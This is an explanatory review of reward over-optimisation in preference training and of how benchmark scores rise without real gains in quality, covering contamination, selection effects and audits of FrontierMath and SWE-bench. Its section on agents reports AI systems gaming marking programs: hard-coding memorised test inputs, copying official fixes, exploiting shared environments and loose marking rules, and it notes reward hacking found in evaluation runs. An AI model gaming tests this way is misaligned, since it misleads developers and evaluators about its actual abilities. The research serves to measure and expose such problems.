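Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons. They tried DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against those in the dataset. As the models diverged further from the starting model, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

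The formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results support a rise followed by a fall, but they don't show which of the two formulas is right. *RePO* (2025) reports a good fit for another direct method, using a different measure of optimisation instead of KL divergence.

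A developer can't rely on training statistics to show when to stop training. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between win rate and how accurately the implied reward distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. Correcting for answer length didn't fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

They attribute the decline partly to how little the comparisons constrain the trained model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting model finds A and B equally likely. The data contain two comparisons between A and B, with one win each, and none involving C. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the trained model gives A and B equal probability, whether that is 50% each or 1% each with the other 98% going to C. In real datasets, nearly all possible answers are, like C, never compared.

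### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat rule for the effect of more comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias proposed one. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

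They derived this from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all answers relevant. They proved that no method, however clever, can beat the starting model by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two limits. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by $\delta$ takes at least $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, so a budget of $K$ nats allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is the square-root rise at the start of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and in this model the comparisons give no information about any other answers. The developer can do no better than find the best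 of the relevant answers, and the best of $m$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset and a proxy that, for large budgets, come within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound.

They advise letting the KL budget grow in step with $\log(pM)$. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies another 0.69 nats, which in a large best-of-n search means about twice as many draws. The gain in quality is small. If $p$ is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about a quarter.

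Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the rule can be used to adjust the stopping point as data accumulate but not to locate it in the first place. A developer would first have to find the peak for one dataset by experiment. The theorem also assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's quality given the comparisons. With such a proxy, extra optimisation eventually stops helping but never does harm. Quality falls when the proxy is worse than that, and with a poor proxy it may well peak before the budget runs out.

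Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, then applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

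This rules out fast growth with data, but it supports the square root less strongly. For the same proxy, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A square root is nearly a straight line over this range, because $\log M$ only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root did fit significantly better for the two larger proxies when the labels were free of noise.

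The fit of 97% to 99% given in the abstract holds only for the runs without label noise. In another set of runs, random noise reversed about a third of the preferences, and the fit dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%. That is still close, and human preferences are noisy too. But the fits concern the height of the peak, not the number of nats needed to reach it, so the stopping rule rests more on the theory than on the experiment. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model against the proxies.

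### Checks against people and exact verifiers

In all of these experiments a model judged quality, and its scores can differ from human judgement. In the riddle above, the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, although most people would call the sponge the right answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covers only the gap between the proxy and the labels it learned from. Labels can also differ from what people want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, for example, a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. If the proxy and gold model share such a fault, training can exploit it without lowering the gold score, and true quality may peak sooner than the curves suggest.

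Researchers rely on gold models mostly because human scoring is expensive. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that people can't provide numerical scores quickly enough to keep up with a training run, and uses GPT-4o instead.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human ratings. They took existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and often let one person's ratings serve as the proxy and the average of the others as true quality. Giving more and more weight to items with high proxy scores then imitates optimisation. They show mathematically that for small divergences the gain in quality is approximately

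$$A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} + B\,\mathrm{KL},$$

which is the best-of-n formula with $A = \alpha$ and $B = -\beta$. After estimating $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items, they predicted the gain on the rest. For the summaries, the average gain at a divergence of 0.10 nats was 0.215 rating points, and the predictions were off by 0.017 on average.

This confirms only the very beginning of the curve. The main tests stop at 0.10 nats, while even best-of-2 has a divergence of about 0.19. The formula is also an approximation that would hold near the start for almost any proxy, so its success there is little evidence of what happens at 5 or 10 nats. Choi and colleagues warn that a negative $B$ means the gains are starting to level off but doesn't predict a later fall.

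*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of an actual fall in quality without using a model as the judge. The task was to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. The rules depend on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role, with only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features decided each case. An explanation earns a high true reward if it cites those features and few others.

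One proxy checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so citing extra ones did not lower the score. After 150 training steps on this proxy, the proxy score was 0.940, but true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three settled the decision. Training on the exact reward for the same number of steps raised true reward to 0.871.

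Another proxy rewarded the model for the right decision, whatever reasons it gave. It was no better than chance at telling good explanations from bad ones, yet it did less damage, with true reward ending at 0.714. Nearly every answer got full marks almost immediately, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. A proxy's error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of the harm it will do, because much depends on how easily training can exploit the errors.

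Arunkumar and colleagues did ten further runs with the padding-prone proxy. All ten gave a lower true reward than exact training, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors. The size of the loss varied too much to generalise from. The experiment shows that the fall isn't just an artefact of gold models, but it used models of about 4 billion parameters on a narrow task, so it can't be used to predict how large the fall would be elsewhere.

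They also trained against a language model acting as judge, and that did no harm, but other model-based verifiers have done worse. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes mathematics training in which a small fine-tuned model checked the answers. The model had performed well in advance tests, but after about 450 training iterations its scores diverged sharply from GPT-4o's. Accuracy on the evaluation problems then dropped and training collapsed. This did not happen with the version that had not been fine-tuned, or with a rule-based checker.

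The verifier's accuracy seems to make a large difference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two verifier models marked answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria. The weaker one agreed with a panel of stronger models 76% to 82% of the time, and the language model trained on its marks peaked at step 200. The stronger one agreed 92% of the time, and the model trained on its marks was still improving at the last checkpoint, although the panel still rejected some of the marks it had newly gained. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. The run with the stronger verifier doesn't refute him, since quality might have peaked later if training had continued.

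## How benchmark scores rise without a matching rise in quality

A reward model can score every answer during training, whereas developers usually get a benchmark score only after a training run. They still optimise for that score, and it can rise without a matching rise in quality in four main ways: test questions get into the training data, developers train on material that resembles the test, developers try many versions of a model and publish the best result, or the model passes the marking program's checks without doing the task. Aggregate scores are most vulnerable to whichever of these raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

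### Test questions in the training data

The usual defence against contamination is to delete training text that shares a long run of words with a test question. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that such a filter can miss paraphrased questions and datasets derived from the benchmark.

Controlled experiments confirm that leaked questions raise scores. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small language models trained from scratch on text containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test set, a collection of competition mathematics problems. Scores on MATH rose with the number of copies and with model size.

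Outsiders rarely know what is in a commercial model's training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) worked around this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing a new version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and comparing each model's scores on the two tests. People wrote all 1,205 problems in the new test, GSM1k, without help from a language model, and the researchers kept them private.

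The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models trained on text from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. For a model that gets about 80% right, the difference between its scores on two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a gap of 2 or 3 points but is unlikely to explain one of 8. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size scored lower on the new problems. Many lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, also did substantially worse on them.

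The leading models of the time had almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

Leaked questions explain only part of the gaps. A model that assigns unusually high probability to a test's text has probably seen it before. Such models tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with one of the largest gaps assigned fairly low probability to the GSM8K text. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored each step of a solution, which may have passed on information about GSM8K's solutions without the questions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K examples in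 the training data.

GSM1k covered models from 2024 or earlier, and the best of them already scored over 95% on GSM8K. A more recent study, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), directly examined the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish that data. The study searched all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", texts with the same content as a test question but different wording. The researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and had a language model check the closest matches.

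*Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, reports that the search found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming competition site CodeForces. Many of these may be coincidences, since exercises such as flattening a nested list are common on the web and people can write them without copying MBPP.

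The data for Olmo 3's last training stage, reinforcement learning, contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles that the developers used to evaluate the model. Its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copied puzzles are the likely cause. But reinforcement learning might have improved the model's reasoning without them, so the copies may account for only some of the 4.5-point rise.

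Leaked questions mostly distort scores only on the benchmark they come from, since memorising a logic puzzle doesn't help a model answer a history question. But questions from different benchmarks leak through the same channels. A developer who filters web text carelessly will probably let in questions from several benchmarks, inflating the same model's score on each.

### Training on material that resembles the test

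A developer can remove every test question from the training data and still prepare a model for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and they don't regard it as cheating. Examples include adding questions and answers to the pretraining data and rewriting other text to look more like the test.

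To measure the effect, they compared 56 base models, meaning models that have had no further training in following instructions. Technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so they split the models at November of that year. Newer models might do better simply because developers spent more computing power on them. To allow for this, they fitted each model's accuracy $A$ with

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

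Here $C$ is the computing power used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

The newer models led the older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test. Every model then received the same extra training before being tested again. This training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the lead shrank to about half a point on each test.

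After the extra training, accuracy still rose steadily with computing power, so the models had not all reached a ceiling that would hide a real difference between them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the lead on purpose by giving the extra training to copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When they trained both groups further, the difference disappeared again.

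For MMLU, researchers could identify what the newer models had practised. Evaluators can put the same question in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks one. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation counts as its answer. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use the cloze format.

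| Test | Newer models' lead, cloze | Newer models' lead, multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | not significant | 7 points | not significant |
| ARC | not significant | 12 points | not significant |
| HellaSwag | not significant | 11 points | not significant |

The newer models led only when they could see the options, most likely because they were better at multiple-choice questions. If they had known more, they should have led in both formats. Memorised test questions would not explain their lead on ARC and HellaSwag, because that lead appeared only after the format changed.

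This is a shared error, represented by $h_i$ in the equation for the tracking assumption. One practice raised scores by similar amounts on three tests that measure different things, so averaging them would have kept nearly all of the increase. The practice also distorted comparisons between developers. The Qwen 1.5 models looked far better than Llama 2 and Pythia for the computing power used to train them, but after equal training the three families followed almost the same trend. Equal training also reduced the apparent progress since November 2023, measured by the best accuracy available at each level of computing power, to about a sixth of its original size.

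Developers can now have a language model write practice material in bulk. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, study "benchmaxxing", which means training on synthetic data that resembles a benchmark but doesn't contain its test questions. Their Inflation Score measures how much such data widens the gap between the benchmark and a held-out set that calls for the same abilities. If $B$ is accuracy on the benchmark and $H$ accuracy on the held-out set, it can be written as

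$$\text{Inflation} = (B_{\text{with}} - H_{\text{with}}) - (B_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{without}}),$$

where "with" and "without" refer to the synthetic data.

Suppose a model trained without the data scores 50% on the benchmark and 48% on the held-out set, and one trained with it scores 70% and 55%. The gap grows from 2 points to 15, so the inflation is 13 points. The benchmark score rose by 20 points, and the other 7 carried over to the held-out set. Subtracting the original gap allows for the possibility that the held-out questions are harder. In controlled experiments, Thankaraj and colleagues found that synthetic data could inflate a score as much as training on the test set.

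Factory-GSM, a rewrite of GSM8K, was made to test whether the models' gains survived a change of setting. It keeps the structure of each solution but changes the story. In one GSM8K problem, James sends a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. In a rewritten version, a machine might produce 3 parts for each of 2 customers twice a week, and the task would be to find how many parts it makes in a year. Both answers are 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, or 624. Models optimised for benchmark scores did substantially worse on the rewritten problems, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts tied to how GSM8K presents problems.

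An audit of 46 released open-weight models found similar patterns. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because outsiders usually can't remove the suspect data and retrain a released model to see what its gap would have been.

This kind of preparation can produce error in one component of the aggregate or error shared across several, depending on what the material imitates. Imitating GSM8K's word problems mainly raises scores on GSM8K, while multiple-choice practice raises scores on every test in that format.

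### Trying many versions and publishing the best

As with best-of-n, publishing only the best of many versions makes the winner look better than it is. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, that a few large developers could test models there privately and withhold the weaker results. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. The arena's operators replied that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked. They also objected that the study's simulation of the advantage treated all the variants as equally good. When variants differ in quality, they argued, part of the winner's higher score reflects a better model.

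A rough calculation shows how much this objection matters. On the arena's scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds that users prefer the higher-rated model. After 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 27 equally good variants would therefore be rated, on average, about 13 points too high through luck alone. If the variants' true ratings instead varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would be rated, on average, about 24 points above the average variant, and about 17 of those points would reflect a higher true rating while the other 7 would be luck.

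Selection can find a better model, as the operators argued, but it also inflates the winner's rating, as Singh and colleagues argued. Rating the winner on fresh votes would remove the inflation due to luck, but not any advantage from a style that appeals to voters without making the answers more useful. Trying more variants makes such a style easier to find.

Singh and colleagues also argued that large developers benefited from receiving more of the arena's data. In their experiment, training on this data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts from the arena. The arena's operators pointed out that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how people would have voted.

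Selection also happens inside companies, where it doesn't appear on any leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the gaps on GSM1k may come from developers choosing the final version of a model by its benchmark scores. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining data mixtures through extensive trials on benchmarks.

*BAITBENCH* lists repeated use of the same held-out set as a separate way for test information to reach a model, because it can happen without any test question entering the training data. Total marks alone can reveal information about the answers. Suppose someone fills in 1,000 random answer sheets for a test of 1,000 true-or-false questions and learns only the total mark for each sheet. The best sheet will score about 55%. If they reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then take the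 majority answer to each question across all the sheets, they will score about 79% without knowing anything about the subject. Developers don't work like this, but repeatedly adjusting a model to the same benchmark can leak information in a similar way.

A version's luck on one benchmark has little to do with its luck on another, so when developers select on one benchmark at a time, the resulting error is specific to that benchmark. If they pick the version with the best average, they favour versions that were lucky on several benchmarks. A style that appeals to many judges causes a shared error because it can raise scores on several benchmarks at once.

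### Agents that satisfy the scorer without doing the task

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running programs, editing files or browsing the web. A program usually marks the result. This setup gives the agent more ways to get marks it hasn't earned, and researchers call this reward hacking.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an entire operating system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests, which the agent could run while it worked. The visible tests check features one at a time. Hidden tests check the same features in combination, as real use would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking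 by the gap

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies tested. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution is under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

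Stronger models had smaller gaps. The gap includes both deliberate shortcuts and ordinary failures, so we can't conclude from it that stronger models are less inclined to cheat. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. Others built each feature separately and failed to make them work together, as an honest but inexperienced programmer might.

Since visible scores were close to 100% for every model, the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden score, so a smaller gap mostly reflects a better program. The hidden tests are also harder by design, and unlike the Inflation Score, the gap has no baseline to correct for the difference in difficulty. Whatever causes the gap, a developer who sees only the visible score still has a measure that overstates how well the program works.

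As agents made more attempts, the typical gap stayed above zero and the worst gaps often grew. For Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the gap was largest under the strategy that always keeps the version with the best visible score. That fits the earlier results on selecting by a proxy, but the open-source agent OpenCode had its largest gap under a strategy that explores several branches at once.

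An agent can also score highly by exploiting flaws in how a benchmark is scored. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for ways to score highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks. They ran it on 10 popular agent benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and desktop computing. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task, and it identified 219 separate flaws.

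Many of the flaws come from poor separation between the agent and the marking program. On some benchmarks, the two share an environment or the agent can reach the reference answers. Others rely on results the agent could have altered. Loose marking rules can also give credit to a wrong answer that contains the right keywords.

BenchJack was built to find flaws, so its results don't show how ordinary agents behave. Wang and colleagues also cite several real cases. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 reportedly scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the project's history. Without those answers it would have scored about 61%, or somewhat more if it could have solved some of those tasks itself. They also report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking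 in more than 30% of evaluation runs with two 2025 models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. The researchers counted a score as misleading only if a shortcut was available, the agent used it and the marking program gave credit for the result. A language model made the initial judgements, which the researchers checked against the records. They report evidence of available shortcuts and reward hacking in 67% of runs on Frontier Science and in two thirds of the tasks in AutoLab.

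In the cases that had a usable comparison score for the same task without the shortcut, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 to the score, where full marks are 1. These figures cover only those cases, so they aren't an estimate of how inflated the benchmarks are overall.

Whether a shortcut is illegitimate can depend on what the test is for. In one AutoLab task, the agent had to find an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. It reproduced a published design known to be optimal and got full marks. That would satisfy someone who needed a sorting network, but it shows very little about whether agents can discover algorithms, and Shao and colleagues count the score as misleading.

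Each flaw belongs to a particular benchmark, so fixing it corrects only one component of the aggregate score. But the same kinds of flaw recur across benchmarks, and a model that tends to look for them could gain on many at once, including new ones that its developers never trained it on. The error in its scores would then be largely shared across benchmarks.

### When training towards a test teaches the skill

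Models trained on a benchmark's task may learn something useful, just as pupils who practise on past chemistry papers usually learn some chemistry. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same training on the test task before comparing scores. They liken such training to the altitude training that gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and athletes came to consider it an excellent way to prepare. Giving every model the same preparation makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether the preparation improved anything besides the test score.

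The best evidence of whether a higher benchmark score reflects better quality is whether the gain extends to other questions and benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues split benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on one half, using either the original questions or paraphrases of them. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied most of the worked solutions. They then tested the model on both halves and on a different benchmark of a similar kind.

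One of the benchmarks was MuSR, in which the model solves long murder mysteries. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half of the questions used for training and the half held out, whether the model had trained on the original questions or reworded versions. Memorising answers can't explain the gain on questions the model had never seen. But its score on True Detective, another set of mysteries, didn't change, so it had learned something general about MuSR's questions that didn't help it solve these other mysteries.

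Results for the Python test MBPP were more mixed. Training on the original problems raised accuracy by 17 points on the half the model had seen and by 2 on the other half, which looks like memorisation. Training on reworded problems raised it by 9 and 7 points respectively. This also led to an unexpected jump on HumanEval, a different Python test, so here the model probably did get better at programming. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the reworded problems were varied enough that the model had to generalise to some extent.

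The MuSR result limits what one can conclude from GSM1k. A new test that closely imitates an old one can expose memorised questions, but a model that has learned the old test's style will do well on both. The small gaps between the leading models' scores on the two tests in 2024 are good evidence against heavy memorisation, but much weaker evidence against the kind of gain that Olmo 3 made on MuSR.

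The size of that gain calls for caution. Olmo 3's own training data contained nothing like MuSR, so the experiment shows only what such data could do. Part of the gain also came from the worked solutions, since a better teacher model led to larger gains. But when Spiesberger and colleagues mixed a realistic share of reworded questions into other training data, accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and in two generations of another open model, Qwen.

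A model with an inflated score can also have real ability. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues note that it performed similarly to Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size.

The 19-point lead of newer models on GSM8K is hard to classify. It disappeared after older and newer models received equal training on 600,000 mathematics problems, but such training can teach mathematics as well as the style of a test. The newer models may therefore have had a real advantage that the older ones could quickly acquire. On MMLU, hiding the answer options separates knowledge from practice at multiple choice, but GSM8K questions have no options. Rewriting the problems, as in Factory-GSM, comes closer to separating mathematical ability from familiarity with the test, because a model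 that has learned the mathematics should be able to solve the same problem when it is about machine parts.

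## Benchmarks with faulty tasks or the wrong target

Training towards a benchmark can make it unreliable, but many benchmarks are already faulty when they are released. Some tasks reject good answers because the answer key is wrong or the marking program requires a detail that the instructions don't mention. Others accept bad answers because the marking program checks too little. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, so the total score doesn't show how common either is.

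Both faults may do little harm at first. Suppose a programming benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 70 are sound, 10 accept almost any solution, and 20 reject every solution that doesn't use a particular function name missing from the instructions. A model that can solve half of the sound tasks scores 45 and one that can solve 80% of them scores 66, so the benchmark still ranks the better model higher.

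Eventually developers build a model that can do all 70 sound tasks. It scores 80, and getting better at programming won't raise that score. Only a model that can reproduce the function names can earn the last 20 points, perhaps because the original solutions were in its training data. Developers who keep choosing the highest-scoring version are then selecting for memorisation. In the equation for the tracking assumption, $f_b$ is now flat, and the remaining differences between models come from $e_{ib}$.

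### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Expert mathematicians write the problems, other experts review them, and a program checks the answers. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

For a long time the error rate looked low. Epoch AI had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* puts the original estimate at 7%, counting fatal ambiguities and mistakes in the answer key or checking program. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, with the changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*:

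| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems after | 295 | 43 |

Altogether, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) changed. Some of the errors may not have been fatal, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 7%. But chance can't explain the difference. If 42% of problems had errors, even a random sample of 20 would have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of containing at most one faulty problem. The early reviewers probably missed many errors, which is easy when checking an answer properly means solving a problem that takes days.

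According to Backlist's summary of Epoch AI's announcement, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left rankings broadly similar. If that is right, the faults had little effect on comparisons between models, but they would still have misled anyone trying to work out the limits of AI. The earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, however often they tried. They may have failed some of the other 30% because the problems were faulty.

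Corrections don't always affect models equally. Epoch AI fixed the wording of one Tier 4 problem in January 2026 and gave it again to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. On a set of 50 problems, each is worth 2 percentage points.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was checked more than most benchmarks. OpenAI created it in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench to filter out faulty ones. Its 500 tasks come from problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code and has to write a fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails until the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

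By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

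They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the report never mentions, so a working fix fails if its function has another name. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the report didn't request. One of these tasks comes from a change that repaired three faults in a mathematical function. The report describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining 7 tasks had other faults.

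Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so if no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only a little above the best score at the time. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the report doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned this parameter and roughly which software version introduced it, information found in the project's release notes.

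Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Models could have solved some of these tasks by correctly guessing how the project's programmers name things. OpenAI tested for memorisation directly by having GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one task's description and solution when given only the task's ID. The models had therefore seen some of the tasks in training, but the test didn't measure how many points they gained from it.

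OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that reject good answers, but it would have missed most tests that accept bad answers, because models tend to pass those tasks.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's checks had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

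An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, running its tests and studying models' attempts, and a researcher decided whether it was broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, so the two counts aren't fully independent. Both could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

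OpenAI sorted the faults into four types: tests that are too strict, instructions that omit requirements, instructions that mislead, and tests that check too little. The first three usually cause good solutions to fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asks for a single space but has a hidden test that expects two. The fourth lets incomplete solutions pass.

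A score of 80.3% looks impossible on a benchmark where about 30% of the tasks are broken. It would be, if a broken task were one that no model could pass. The score corresponds to 587 tasks passed, which allows some simple arithmetic:

| | Researcher's count | Engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Highest score without passing a broken task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
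| Fewest broken tasks the best model can have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Its possible score on the other tasks | 73–100% | 70–100% |

By the engineers' count, the best model passed at least 105 broken tasks, and more if it failed any sound ones. Tests that check too little can't account for all of these passes. The engineers named such tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the broken tasks the model passed had a different main fault.

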